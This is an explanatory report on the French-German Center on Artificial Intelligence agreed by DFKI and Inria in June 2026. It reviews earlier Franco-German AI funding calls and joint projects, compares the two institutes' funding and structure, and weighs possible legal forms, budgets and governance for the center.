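# The French-German Center on Artificial Intelligence founded by DFKI and Inria

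## The agreement of June 2026 and the two institutes that signed it

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI, from its German initials) and Inria agreed on 18 June 2026 to set up the French-German Center on Artificial Intelligence. DFKI is a non-profit company, and Inria is France's national public research institute for digital science and technology. They signed the agreement in Paris at VivaTech, a large yearly technology fair, with both countries' research ministers present. The founders want the center to run joint research projects and turn them into prototypes and software, to train researchers and move them between the two countries, and to advise politicians and companies on AI.

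The fullest account of the agreement is DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a press release from the day of the signing. The trade press repeated its main points, as in Elektroniknet's *DFKI und Inria gründen deutsch-französisches Zentrum für KI*, which appeared five days later. DFKI is one of the two parties to the agreement, and its release mixes what the institutes had already done with what they hoped to do.

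### The signing at VivaTech

The tenth VivaTech fair ran from 17 to 20 June 2026 and highlighted Germany. Business France (2026), the French agency for exports and foreign investment, expected nearly 180,000 visitors and up to 15,000 startups. According to the program in Saarland Informatics Campus' *Working Together for Applied AI*, the ceremony was scheduled for 18 June from 10:00 to 10:30 a.m. on the stage of the German exhibition area. At their booth nearby, DFKI and Inria showed two joint projects, on sign language translation and brain-computer interfaces.

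Dorothee Bär, Germany's Federal Minister for Research, Technology and Space, attended, as did Philippe Baptiste, France's Minister for Higher Education, Research and Space. The photograph in Deutschlandfunk's *Deutschland und Frankreich planen gemeinsames KI-Zentrum* (2026) shows them with Antonio Krüger, head of DFKI; Bruno Sportisse, head of Inria; Philipp Slusallek, who directs DFKI's Saarbrücken site; and David Lindemann, head of the state chancellery of Saarland, the German state on the French border where that site lies. Saarland University's notice of 8 July, *KI-Land Saarland soll Europas Zukunft sichern* (2026), says the center is meant to make Europe less dependent on the big technology companies and to advance Saarland itself.

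The plan was some months old by then. In November 2025 the two institutes gave a fifteen-minute talk at a conference held by the consulting firm Artefact. Artefact's program entry for the talk, *Inria x DFKI* (2025), had the subtitle "Creating a bi-national AI Research Powerhouse".

France and Germany started several other technology ventures in the same weeks that are easy to confuse with the center but are separate from the agreement between DFKI and Inria. On 19 June, again at VivaTech, French and German ministers received a report on breakthrough innovation. The report recommends that France create an agency that can work with SPRIND, the German federal agency for such innovation, according to Clubic's *La France s'inspire de l'Allemagne pour avoir sa propre agence d'innovation* (2026). In July the two governments agreed that their national AI safety bodies, INESIA in France and the new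 DE-AISI in Germany, would cooperate, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*.

The founders justified the center mainly by digital sovereignty, which means roughly the ability of a state or region to choose, run and control the digital technology it depends on (people dispute the exact definition). Sovereignty was also a prominent theme at the fair. Digital Watch's *AI, sovereignty and infrastructure dominate the opening day of VivaTech 2026* describes how Henna Virkkunen, an Executive Vice President of the European Commission, presented plans for more chip production, more data centers and more open-source software in Europe. Those plans concern infrastructure, while DFKI and Inria offer research. Krüger said their agreement goes "beyond mere declarations of intent". Sportisse called the center "one answer to the AI challenge" and said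 it needed partners who trust each other, a joint long-term roadmap, and the support of the AI research clusters around the two institutes.

Bär, by contrast, expects the center to do joint research on secure and trustworthy AI, "fully aligned with European standards". Trustworthy AI is AI whose makers can show that it meets stated requirements such as safety, robustness, transparency and human oversight. This is the most specific description of a research subject in the release. The release contains no statement from Baptiste, but AI Grid, a network for young AI researchers with close ties to DFKI, reports that both ministers stressed the value of French-German cooperation at the fair.

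### What the founders announced

DFKI describes the center as a "permanent, institutionalized structure", unlike the project-by-project cooperation that the two institutes had run since a 2020 memorandum. The center has four announced parts.

The core of the center is the Project Factory, which is meant to turn the two institutes' joint research and development projects into prototypes and software. Companies from both countries will get direct access to projects, starting in manufacturing, health and mobility, and the founders want applications to reach the market quickly. DFKI does not explain how the Factory will choose its projects or on what terms companies will get access.

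The talent and mobility programs are to offer researchers careers that span both countries, along with joint summer schools.

A scientific think tank is to study the social effects of AI and recommend action, improve public understanding of AI, and advise politicians and businesses on regulation, ethics and standards. DFKI already has some involvement in standards. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) lists memberships in the information technology committee of the German standards body DIN, the European telecommunications standards institute ETSI, and the European Trustworthy AI Association.

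The last part is openness to other partners, which is central to both the release and the center's description as an "open" center. Research clusters, universities, companies and public administrations from France, Germany and beyond may join. DFKI names none that have. The most likely candidates are the groups that met in Saarbrücken in November 2025, when French researchers attended the yearly meeting of the German AI competence centers for the first time. DFKI's *German and French AI competence centres strengthen European AI sovereignty* lists BIFOLD, the Lamarr Institute and the Tübingen AI Center among the German groups, and Inria, ANITI, DATAIA, ENACT and 3IA Côte d'Azur among the French ones.

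DFKI said that from July 2026 the institutes would gradually build up the center's structures and set up offices at their existing sites in both countries. The first programs would start in late 2026. There is no indication in this timetable of a new building or a single headquarters.

### Between signing and founding

The text of the release describes an agreement to establish the center, with the work still to come, although the headline has DFKI and Inria "establish" it and Krüger speaks of its founding. Other observers were more careful. Deutschlandfunk reported that the two institutes were planning a center and would build it up by the end of the year, a firmer deadline than any in the release. AI Grid referred to an announcement. Three weeks after the ceremony, Saarland University still wrote that DFKI and Inria "want to" build the center.

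So the signing is well documented, and the founding is not. The public traces since then are thin:

- On 24 June 2026 DFKI's page on its French-German cooperation described the 2020 memorandum and the joint projects, with no word on the center.
- In August DFKI published an issue of its magazine, *Wie KI sich in der Welt orientiert*. Its editorial praises the cooperation with Inria in half a sentence and does not mention the center.
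- In early December the eight releases in DFKI's *Press Releases* covered, among other things, a new laboratory for AI in cancer research, another for the food industry and a new research department in Osnabrück. None was about the center.

None of these notices mentions an opened office, an appointed director or a started program. DFKI evidently does announce new units, so this is some evidence that the center has not reached those stages, but it is weak because the list holds only eight releases and a notice from September could have dropped off it. Some weeks of "late 2026" also remained, so it is too early to say that the founders have missed their date. No separate announcement by Inria has been found either, although the June release lists an Inria press officer as a contact alongside DFKI's spokesperson, which suggests that both institutes endorse the text. The release refers readers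 to the center's own website for further information, and that is the first place to check whether an office is open, followed by the two press offices. On the German side, the people to ask are probably Slusallek, whom DFKI names as its coordinator for Inria, and Anselm Blocher, who runs the French-German cooperation day to day.

The plan for the center has large gaps. The release gives no budget, headcount, legal form or director's name. The missing legal form is the most awkward for a possible partner, because a company that wants to join a project cannot tell whether it would sign a contract with the center, DFKI, Inria or both institutes. The missing budget makes the center's scale hard to judge. The wording of the release would fit either four joint projects a year with two coordinators or an institute with a hundred staff.

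Some accounts give the center the further task of preparing bids for large public projects. DFKI's release does not mention this task, and the origin of the statement is unclear, but it is fairly plausible. Artefact's program for the talk of November 2025 lists "contributions to major European programmes" among the existing joint activities of DFKI and Inria. In April 2026 Sportisse, Inria's head, was present when French and German industry leaders handed over a joint report on AI for industry. According to the Institut Mines-Télécom (2026), a French group of engineering schools that took part, the report's proposals are meant to feed into a planned Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI) on AI. An IPCEI is a joint project of several EU states that may receive more public subsidy than EU law usually allows. Inria's head is thus connected with at least one very large public program.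 None of this shows that DFKI and Inria wrote such a task into their agreement, and a partner should not count on it until one of them confirms it.

### DFKI and Inria side by side

The two institutes are less alike than the German press suggests when it calls Inria DFKI's "counterpart". The figures below for DFKI come from its *Company Profile* and its annual accounts, *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*. Those for Inria come from Artefact's *French-German Tech Lab*, a conference page on which French and German research organizations introduce themselves.

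| | DFKI | Inria |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-profit limited company (GmbH), founded in 1988 | Public research establishment |
| Owners | Companies, universities and the Fraunhofer society | The French state |
| Funding | Project grants and industry contracts | State funding, plus project grants and contracts |
| People | About 960 staff and 600 graduate students | More than 3,800 scientists |
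| Research units | 29 departments | 220 project teams |
| Sites | Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Oldenburg, Osnabrück, Darmstadt; laboratories in Berlin and Lübeck; a branch in Trier | Centers in several French cities, including Paris, Rennes and Grenoble |

The two institutes differ most in their funding. DFKI has no institutional base funding, according to its Bundestag register entry, and depends on the projects it wins. In 2025 it received grants from 22 public bodies. The register lists each grant as a €10,000 range, and the ranges add up to about €71 million. The federal research ministry paid the most, about €25.5 million, followed by the economics ministry with €9.1 million and the European Commission with €8.6 million. Six German states together paid nearly €18 million, each for research at DFKI's sites in that state.

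DFKI has little money to spare, according to its 2025 accounts. Its total output was €93.8 million, down from €96.2 million the year before, and it spent €72.1 million on staff. It ended the year with a surplus of €47,576, after a loss of about €331,000 in 2024. Its cash fell from €13.9 million to €6.4 million, which is about one month's payroll. DFKI can provide a new center with some desks and a coordinator, but it could hardly pay for a research program in advance from its own funds, so most of the German half of the center will probably have to wait for grants.

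Inria depends less on project funding because the French state funds it as an institution and employs its permanent researchers as civil servants. (Inria's annual report gives the size of its budget.) An Inria team can therefore often start on a new subject before any project money arrives. In a joint project, the French side will probably be ready first, while the German side still has to find a funder. DFKI may also be the first to move, since a department under pressure to win projects has good reason to take up whatever subject a ministry or company will pay for. A permanent researcher at Inria has less reason to follow.

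The units that would have to work together also differ in size. DFKI's 29 departments average about 54 people each, including students and administrators, while Inria's project teams average about 17 scientists. These averages are crude, and DFKI also has competence centers and "living labs" that cut across its departments. Still, a typical joint project pairs one small Inria team with part of a much larger DFKI department, and a DFKI department that wants French partners for its whole subject may need several Inria teams.

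Inria shares most of those teams with research universities, so when a French team joins the center, a university may have a say over staff time or rights in the results. Universities are also involved in DFKI, but as shareholders and members of its supervisory board, where they sit with the federal government, several states and a number of companies.

The center is meant to make Europe less dependent on the big technology companies, but several of them own, or recently owned, shares in DFKI, one of its founders. A DFKI flyer with figures for 2022 lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel among the shareholders, along with SAP, Bosch, Volkswagen and Deutsche Telekom. In 2025 Intel gave DFKI between €330,000 and €340,000 for basic research, nearly all the donations DFKI received that year. The shareholders may have changed since the flyer, and owning a share in a non-profit company does not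 prove influence over its research. Partners concerned about dependence could ask whether the American shareholders will have access to the center's results, and on what terms.

The two institutes put research to use differently. DFKI works toward product functions, prototypes and patentable solutions, much of it under contract to industry. Inria, by its own description, supports paths ranging from open-source software to the founding of startups. The two approaches overlap, and DFKI also has spin-off companies. Teams in the Project Factory should decide early whether to patent their results or release the code as open source, since the two institutes may well start from different assumptions.

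Inria also has a national role that DFKI lacks. Since January 2024 it has been responsible for France's Digital Programs Agency, which is meant to get universities and research institutes to work together on digital research. DFKI is one of six members of the network of German AI competence centers, and the other five belong to universities. When the founders invite others to join, Inria can approach French universities with a state mandate, whereas DFKI will have to persuade its peers. Some of them may wonder why the French-German center should belong to DFKI rather than the network.

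## What Franco-German AI cooperation had produced before

The French and German governments had already promised a joint AI center in 2018, but instead built a funding network that paid for 34 joint projects. It is easy to find out who won the money and what they planned, but much harder to find out what they delivered. *Future Cooperation in AI Research, Development, and Infrastructures* (2025), a joint paper by the two countries' research ministries (BMFTR and MESR), reports only a number of projects and a sum of money for past funding. The ministries add that the results "should be better showcased and valorized".

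### The center promised in 2018

In their coalition agreement of March 2018, Germany's Christian Democrats and Social Democrats agreed to set up with "our French partners" an "öffentlich verantwortetes Zentrum für künstliche Intelligenz", a publicly accountable center for artificial intelligence (Bundesregierung, 2018, p. 35). The commitment is one sentence long and gives no date, site or budget.

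French politicians liked the idea too. In October 2018, Waserman asked the French government in a written question about progress on a joint agency and proposed Strasbourg and Karlsruhe as its hosts (*Agence franco-allemande centrée sur l'intelligence artificielle*). The German states near the French border preferred to build on what they already had, such as DFKI in Saarbrücken (Internationale Politik, 2018).

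The plan shrank within months. By July 2018 the German government was writing only of linking and expanding the two countries' competence centers. On 1 October the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reported that there would be no physical center, because the German side could not agree on a site within Germany. The German states had competing interests, while researchers wanted a place that would attract experts from abroad.

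Liberal members of parliament asked the government why the search had failed. In its answer, in the Bundestag's *Zukunft des geplanten deutsch-französischen Zentrums für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), the government said it had never searched for a site or intended to create a central institute. It said France and Germany had agreed on a "virtual center" linking existing institutes, and that this was in no way a substitute. The coalition agreement had said "center" and not "central institute", so it is compatible with the government's answer, though few of its readers would have expected a network.

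In its AI strategy of November 2018, the German government replaced the plan for a joint center in the ordinary sense with a research and development network. It promised a yearly call for proposals in basic research, joint conferences, staff exchanges, joint doctorates and summer schools, as well as shared clusters for industries such as healthcare and robotics. The French government put the yearly call at €3 million in its reply to Waserman. In another question to the Bundestag, opposition members complained that the German government stressed cooperation with France without having ambitious, coordinated plans for it.

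### From the Aachen Treaty to a timetable

France and Germany signed the Treaty of Aachen on 22 January 2019 to renew their cooperation. In Article 21 they agreed to work more closely on digital research, including AI, and to set up a coordination process and joint funding for shared research programs. They made the AI network one of the priority projects under the treaty.

On 16 October 2019 in Toulouse, four ministers signed the French and German governments' detailed roadmap for the network, the *Feuille de route relative à un réseau de recherche et d’innovation*. It sets many deadlines, but it weakens the treaty's wording on joint funding because, under the annex on research, each country bears its own costs unless the two agree otherwise. The following table compares the promises that can be checked with later events.

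| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| A call for basic research every year (German AI strategy, 2018) | Two calls, in 2020 and 2022 |
| A first research call in 2020 (Toulouse roadmap) | The call opened on 22 October 2020 |
| New support for consortia of companies and researchers, with an announcement in April 2020 (Toulouse roadmap) | The innovation call of February 2021 |
| A decision by October 2020 on a Franco-German funding scheme (Toulouse roadmap) | Separate national contributions to the calls |
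| Joint conferences of the two countries' AI centers (German AI strategy, 2018) | French centers first attended the German centers' yearly meeting in November 2025 |
| An external scientific evaluation of the network (German government's answer to parliament, 2018) | The ministries' paper of 2025 cites none |

The pandemic probably explains some of the delay in 2020, but not why a call planned as yearly took place only twice. The ministries report about €25 million for the two research calls, or roughly €4 million a year if spread over 2019 to 2024. That exceeds the promised €3 million a year, unless the French government meant only its own share.

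The German government soon counted the roadmap itself as a success. In its November 2019 progress report, *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie*, it wrote that cooperation with France had become much closer, citing the month-old declaration of Toulouse as evidence.

### Two research calls and one innovation call

The two research ministers signed a further declaration of intent on the network before any funding was paid out. Katharina Morik, who coordinated the German centers' work with the French ones, played a large part in drafting it, according to ML2R's *Deutschland und Frankreich unterzeichnen Joint Declaration of Intent* (2020).

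The research call offered two kinds of grant. According to ANR (2020), the French research funding agency, a French and a German research institution could apply together for a four-year project and ask for €300,000 to €400,000. Teams that also included companies could apply for three years and €600,000 to €800,000. According to the trade publication ActuIA, the funders chose 21 projects, 11 purely academic and 10 with companies, and gave them €12 million, half from each country. These are ordinary research grants, averaging about €570,000. Their subjects range from controlling heat pumps and reconstructing heart scans to two-handed robots and a program that teaches handwriting.

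The second call, in 2022, added nine projects, including one on monitoring forests and one on managing railway traffic. ANR listed transport, energy and industrial production among the call's fields. DLR Projektträger, the agency that administers such grants for the German side, lists 29 projects from both calls in *zur Deutsch-Französischen Kooperation auf dem Gebiet der Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI)*, the same number as the ministries give. But ActuIA named 21 winners of the first call, which would bring the total to 30. The extra project is AFFAI, on affordable AI, which only ActuIA lists. It may have lost its German partner or never started.

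The sums do not fit together well either. If the first call cost €12 million and both cost €25 million, the nine later projects received about €1.4 million each, two and a half times as much as the earlier ones. A larger share of them involved companies, which would explain some of the difference, but more likely the two totals cover different things. Anyone calculating a cost per result would first need the individual grant amounts from the funders.

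The economics ministries ran the innovation call, which was meant for work closer to application. It covered risk prevention, crisis management and resilience, a choice that fits its date. Agence Europe's *Franco-German call for projects on artificial intelligence* (2021) reported that each country would provide €10 million over three years. Competition was stiff: 119 partners submitted 25 proposals, and five won, according to ActuIA, which gives the total funding as €17.5 million. BMWK (2022), the German economics ministry, gives €17.9 million. The five projects began in March and April 2022:

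- AIOLOS was to detect disease outbreaks early, predict their spread and estimate the resources needed to control them.
- CONTRAILS was to measure how the trails behind aircraft affect the climate, as a basis for later tests of better flight paths.
- RenovAIte was to produce planning software for renovating homes and streets on a large scale.
- GreenBotAI was to make industrial robots more adaptable and halve the energy that robotic applications use.
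- GANResilRob was to let people teach production robots remotely and adjust production automatically when supplies fail.

Only GreenBotAI's aim includes a number that an outsider could check. Signs of success for the others would be, for example, an outbreak that AIOLOS flagged before the health authorities did, or a city that plans its road repairs with RenovAIte's software. The grants covered about three years, so final reports should be due by now for all five projects, and for the three-year projects of the first research call.

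BMWK lists neither DFKI nor Inria among the partners in the five projects. The German partners include the Fraunhofer Society, the German Weather Service, a university and several companies, and the French ones include Sanofi Pasteur, Thales and the national research center CNRS. The innovation call is therefore some evidence of how French-German AI cooperation works in general, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the center's two founders work together. That evidence has to come from their own projects.

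### What DFKI and Inria did together

DFKI and Inria signed a memorandum of understanding in Saarbrücken on 22 January 2020, the first anniversary of the Aachen Treaty. In the two days before the signing, more than 80 people had met in Nancy to look for common topics. DFKI (2020) listed seven, including explainable AI, language barriers, medicine and computing infrastructure. A steering committee from both managements was to choose the projects and oversee them to completion. The institutes had already submitted joint bids to the European Union for a network of AI research centers. DFKI's announcement gives no budget for the cooperation.

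One result of the memorandum was ENGAGE, which DFKI in Saarbrücken and Inria in Nancy presented in DFKI's *The Faster Way to a New Neural Network* (2022). The German research ministry and the French education ministry funded it. It is not among the 29 projects of the research calls, so it was evidently funded separately.

ENGAGE deals with the computing behind neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of examples. Often there are too few real examples. Dangerous traffic situations are rare, for instance, and a new machine part has no history of wear. Researchers then simulate the data, store it, and train the network on it. In ENGAGE they wanted to run the simulation during training, so that it feeds the network new examples as it learns. Training then doesn't have to wait for the simulation to finish, and researchers can produce data on demand for an unforeseen task.

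A second group of tasks concerned where to run such work. Some parts may suit a supercomputer, others a commercial data center or a small computer next to the machine that collects the data. The team planned a software framework to distribute and monitor large experiments across all of these. Finally, it wanted tools that use memory and different kinds of processors more efficiently. Inria contributed Grid'5000, a large French test system for computing research, and the partners expected access to the French supercomputer Jean-Zay.

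DFKI's announcement gives neither the size of the grant nor an end date, and because it dates from the launch, it can't show whether the plan worked. The obvious way to test the first part is to compare, on the same hardware, how long a network takes to reach a given accuracy when it learns from the live simulation and when it uses the older two-step method. For the framework, one would check whether the code is public, still maintained, and used outside the two institutes. A paper by the Nancy team alone would be a result of ENGAGE, but weak evidence that the cooperation mattered.

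The announcement shows one difficulty with working from grant to grant. The partners wanted to use ENGAGE's results in later joint projects, and DFKI had already applied for funding for related work on large-scale AI. German funders were still reviewing that application when ENGAGE started.

DFKI and Inria extended their cooperation for another three years at VivaTech on 22 May 2024. According to DFKI's *VivaTech 2024* (2024), their joint research since 2020 included brain-computer interfaces, language technology and frugal AI, which needs little data and computing power. On the same day, the two institutes signed an agreement with Triathlon Transfer, a company based at Saarland University, to help start-ups enter each other's markets, and DFKI signed one with the French institute SystemX on trustworthy AI. The joint work continued until at least June 2026, when DFKI announced the presentation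 of the sign language project RoGSiLT and the brain-computer interface project NEARBY.

On 5 and 6 November 2025, the French AI clusters joined the German competence centers' yearly meeting in Saarbrücken. The research ministries had announced the joint meeting as the first of a series of regular events. Pierre Alliez, who coordinates the partnership with DFKI on Inria's side, called it the French cluster network's first scientific pilot meeting outside France. The participants exchanged results and discussed start-ups and very large computing centers. DFKI reports no joint project or budget from the meeting. It says the German federal government provides up to €50 million a year for the five university centers alone. That is twice what both countries together spent on the two joint research calls.

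### How to read this record

Evidence of results starts with things that exist after a grant ends, such as a published method, working code or a product that somebody pays for. Signing an agreement shows only that both parties wanted to be seen to agree, and winning a grant shows only that reviewers liked the plan. Evidence of cooperation also requires some sign that neither side would have managed alone. A paper with authors from both countries is a start, but a paper that runs the French team's software on the German team's data and reports what the combination gained is stronger evidence.

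DFKI's *Impetus for Franco-German AI cooperation* (2025) announced twelve start-ups at the joint stand for VivaTech 2025 and described six of them as DFKI spin-offs. The year before, the companies with DFKI as their academic partner included an invoicing platform and an app that finds travel companions for people afraid of flying. Their place at a joint stand shows that the institutes advertise together, but a company would need a joint project in its history to count as a product of the partnership.

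Some of the record is hard to trace. According to Université Paris Cité, under the declaration behind the research calls, the governments were to draw their conclusions from reports that the partners themselves write and publish. These reports are indispensable for technical detail, but few researchers will write that their project was a disappointment. Companies may also keep quiet about whether they use a result. Official registers can mislead too. OECD's *Call for projects between France and Germany on artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) still lists the innovation call as active, more than three years after the projects began. It describes what RenovAIte's software is supposed to do but gives no outcome. These gaps don't show that the projects failed, but they do mean that a partner should consult the final reports and the project teams rather than rely on summaries.

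Announcements are also easier to produce than evaluations. Ministers can make one at an anniversary or a trade fair before any work has started. An evaluation comes years later, costs money and may embarrass whoever ordered it. It also needs a target to measure against, and in 2018 the German government told parliament that detailed output criteria made little sense for the time being because AI was developing so fast. That is a fair argument against fixing the number of patents in advance, but it hardly applies to counting afterwards how many projects produced software that people use.

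Funders can review their joint programs, as ANR (2026) did for its cooperation with the German research foundation DFG from 2014 to 2025. That review is part of a series that combines surveys, funding data and publication counts. DFG's *Cooperation with Partners in France and Japan* reports that the two agencies and a Japanese partner also chose nine AI projects from 36 proposals and gave them about €7 million. A similar review of the 29 projects from the AI calls would help the center's prospective partners more than another declaration would.

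### Would a permanent structure have helped?

The founders argue that a permanent center will take the partnership further than single projects could. A project ends after three or four years, its doctoral students leave, and nobody is responsible for maintaining the software or telling companies about it. The next project needs a new application, perhaps in two countries with different timetables. A permanent office could maintain the software and prepare the next application before the current grant runs out.

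Parts of the record support this. The yearly call opened only twice, so no team could plan around it. ENGAGE's intended successor depended on a separate decision by German funders. In 2025 the ministries concluded that somebody should collect and present the results, which suggests that nobody had been doing so properly.

But when they started the center in 2026, DFKI and Inria had shared an agenda and a steering committee since 2020, and the 2024 extension would have continued that arrangement into 2027. Krüger said the first memorandum, too, proved "we are not only talking about the French-German AI cooperation". The institutes' main problem was a lack of permanent funding, and DFKI has announced none for the center. A permanent office that must still apply for funding for each project would save some time between grants but would not solve this problem.

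It is also unclear whether short duration limited the earlier projects. Without an evaluation, the problem could equally have been poorly chosen subjects or results that companies never needed. A permanent structure could make either problem worse by keeping weak work going. Open calls can reach groups that the center would miss if it mostly funded its founders' own teams. The innovation call drew 119 partners, and the winners came from outside DFKI and Inria. The center's promised openness to other institutions therefore matters a good deal.

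The center's structure resembles the virtual center of 2018 more than the one in the coalition agreement, because it is to have offices at existing sites and no announced headquarters. The German government defended that model at the time as quick to start and less disruptive for the institutes. Those advantages still apply, but so does the risk that the institutes will relabel work they would have done anyway. The founders could reduce that risk with little effort by publishing, from the first project on, a list of each grant with its partners, end date and results, and by keeping the entries for projects that fail.

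## Setting up one center in two countries: legal form, money and staff

DFKI and Inria have to decide who will receive the center's grants, employ its staff, own its computers and be liable for its unpaid bills. They have disclosed neither a legal form nor a budget, so a prospective partner has to infer how the center might be set up from French, German and EU law, and from the bodies that the two countries already run together.

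### Choosing a legal form

The quickest option is a contract between the institutes. DFKI and Inria would agree on a work program, and each would keep hiring its own staff and applying for its own share of every grant. The center would then be a name for their joint work, and nobody could sue it. However, German civil law can treat two parties that pursue a common purpose as a partnership, with each partner liable for all of the partnership's debts. Lawyers usually add a clause to rule this out, but the institutes also have to act accordingly, for instance by never signing anything in the center's name.

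A contract can support serious research. Max Planck Centers with foreign universities normally rest on agreements of about five years, which the partners can renew after a review. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics, DFKI's neighbor on the Saarbrücken campus, is setting up an AI center of this kind with Stanford's School of Engineering, according to the Max Planck Society's *Max Planck Stanford Center to be established*.

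French institutions often form a joint research unit (*unité mixte de recherche*), putting staff, rooms and money under one director. Outside experts evaluate the unit every few years. It has no legal personality, so the parent institutions still sign the employment contracts and own the equipment. Inria knows this arrangement from the teams it shares with universities. German law has no direct counterpart, so DFKI would have to copy the arrangement by contract.

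The institutes could also found a company or an association under one country's law. A German limited company (GmbH) needs €25,000 in share capital, and its owners normally risk only what they put in. A German registered association needs seven founding members, so DFKI and Inria would have to bring in others, which would suit a center described as open. A French association needs only two. All three can hire, buy and apply for grants in their own name. But one partner would have to work under the other country's law, and Inria, as a public establishment, would probably need its ministries' approval to own part of a German company.

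Such an entity makes most sense if companies will contribute money and vote. The French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2 December 2026) describes the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research laboratory announced by seven countries, as a public-private venture. DFKI and Inria have offered companies access to projects, which does not require them to hold shares.

EU law offers three more forms. The best known, the European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), needs at least three member countries, so France and Germany could not set one up alone. Its members are also states and international organizations rather than institutes. A European Economic Interest Grouping (EEIG) needs only two organizations from different EU countries. Inria has experience with this form through ERCIM, a network of European informatics institutes that it founded in 1989 with a Dutch and a German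 institute. A European Grouping of Territorial Cooperation (EGTC) is for public bodies. Five universities in Basel, Freiburg, Karlsruhe, Mulhouse and Strasbourg use one for their joint campus, Eucor. DFKI would first have to show that it qualifies for an EGTC, since companies own part of it.

Finally, the two governments could create the center by treaty. This would give it the strongest legal basis, but it takes years and usually requires the consent of both parliaments.

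| Form | Who hires and owns equipment | Who receives grants | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Each institute | Each institute | Each institute for its own acts, unless a partnership arises |
| Joint research unit | The parent institutions | The parent that manages the grant | The parent institutions |
| GmbH or association | The new entity | The new entity | The new entity, normally up to its own assets |
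| EEIG | The grouping, with at most 500 employees | The grouping or its members | The members, jointly and without limit, if the grouping can't pay |
| EGTC | The grouping | The grouping or its members | The grouping first, then its members unless they have limited their liability |
| Treaty body | The new body | The new body | As the governments agree |

Some funders may not accept a new entity as an applicant. A new company has no accounts to show, and a funder may prefer DFKI or Inria as the recipient for that reason alone.

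### What existing bodies have chosen

The Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble, which runs a research reactor that supplies neutrons for experiments, combines two of these forms. France and Germany agreed to build it in a convention of 19 January 1967, and Britain joined in 1973. The institute is a civil company under French law, owned by France's atomic energy commission CEA and national research center CNRS, Germany's Jülich research center, and the British research funder. Owners of a French civil company are liable for its debts in proportion to their shares. The owners meet in a steering committee, and the director and deputies come from the three countries. The budget is about €100 million a year. The convention commits the governments for the long term, while the company can hire people and sign contracts like any other French employer.

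A treaty would be out of proportion for an AI center, which mostly needs people, software and time on computers that others own. A reactor justifies a treaty because it runs for decades and must then be dismantled.

A closer model is the Centre Marc Bloch in Berlin, a French-German institute for the social sciences that the two governments founded in 1992. It is a registered association under German law and, in the French system, a joint unit of CNRS and the foreign ministry. The association can employ people in Berlin and apply to German funders, while researchers from CNRS keep their French posts. Both countries' research ministries help fund it. DFKI and Inria could copy this arrangement almost exactly, with Inria in the place of CNRS. An institute set up this way has to follow two sets of rules and write two annual reports.

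A memorandum of understanding signed on the first day of the same VivaTech fair is at the other end of the scale. Institut Mines-Télécom (IMT) and the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large applied research organization, signed it in the presence of Benjamin Haddad, France's minister delegate for Europe, according to IMT's *VivaTech 2026* (2026). It runs for two years and covers hydrogen, smart cities, and cybersecurity together with data spaces (shared systems for exchanging data under agreed rules). AI is included mainly as a tool, for example for urban transport.

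IMT and Fraunhofer plan to exchange expertise, hold workshops and prepare joint projects, particularly for EU research programs. IMT's *L’Institut Mines-Télécom et Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft nouent un partenariat stratégique* (2026) mentions no joint body and no budget. Fraunhofer has nearly 32,000 staff, more than thirty times as many as DFKI, and an annual budget of €3.6 billion, so a lack of money doesn't explain the partnership's modest form. The two organizations don't need a joint body or a shared budget if they only want to find topics and write applications together.

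The smaller agreement is more concrete than the center about its participants. IMT lists four Fraunhofer institutes that may take part, and hydrogen researchers from both sides had already met with industrial partners in Paris on 2 and 3 June. DFKI's release on the center does not list departments or teams.

For DFKI and Inria, a contract with a named director and a common budget line is probably the best start. It could be in force while the first programs begin. If the center later wants to employ its own software engineers or admit a dozen partners, the institutes can found an association and transfer the work to it. Starting with the association would mean spending months on drafting statutes and getting approvals before any coding begins. However, either institute can let a contract lapse. The founders promised a permanent structure, but DFKI and Inria have so far renewed their partnership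 for three years at a time.

### Who pays and who decides

Even a small center would cost more than DFKI can spare. DFKI's payroll for 2025 works out at roughly €75,000 per employee, though the true figure is somewhat lower because the payroll presumably also covers student assistants. At that rate, ten people would cost about €750,000 a year before travel and computing, while DFKI's whole surplus for 2025 would have paid one of them for less than eight months.

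The institutes can contribute staff time instead of money, and in the first year they probably will. This works if they agree beforehand how to count it, because an hour of a professor's time costs a different amount from an hour of a doctoral student's, and the two institutes calculate overheads differently. Without a common rule, each institute can believe that it is contributing more than half.

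How long the funding lasts matters as much as the amount. A French doctoral contract runs for three years, and German doctorates often take longer. If the center's funding is only certain for two years, it can't responsibly hire a doctoral student in the second year. Five years would be a sensible minimum, with a review in the fourth so that staff learn a year ahead whether their jobs will continue.

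A treaty does not guarantee a binational institution's funding. The Franco-German University, which supports joint degree programs, was established by an agreement between the two governments in 1997. In *Politisch gewollt, finanziell unter Druck*, its vice president, von Hülsen-Esch (2026), recalls the prosperity and great openness of the founding period and warns of the consequences of possible cuts. If the university has to defend its budget after nearly thirty years of political support, a center with only a contract and public backing from ministers should expect to do the same.

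Giving two partners equal votes is the obvious way to share control, but it leads to deadlock whenever they disagree. The French-German Research Institute of Saint-Louis, a defense laboratory in Alsace that the two governments created by treaty in 1958, has one French and one German director, and the two defense ministries share its costs. This reassures both governments, but the two directors have to get along. A small center would do better with one director and a deputy from the other institute, who swap roles after a fixed term.

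The institutes also need to agree on who makes which decisions, depending on their importance. The director could approve projects and hires within the annual budget. The board could approve the work program by majority vote, but require unanimity to set the budget, admit new partners or close the center. The promised openness to new partners makes these rules urgent, because a third member with a full vote could settle every disagreement between the founders, while a member without one has little reason to pay. A common compromise is to allocate votes in proportion to contributions. DFKI says it already has an international scientific advisory board that reviews its projects, and a similar panel could advise the center on which projects to choose without taking sides between the owners.

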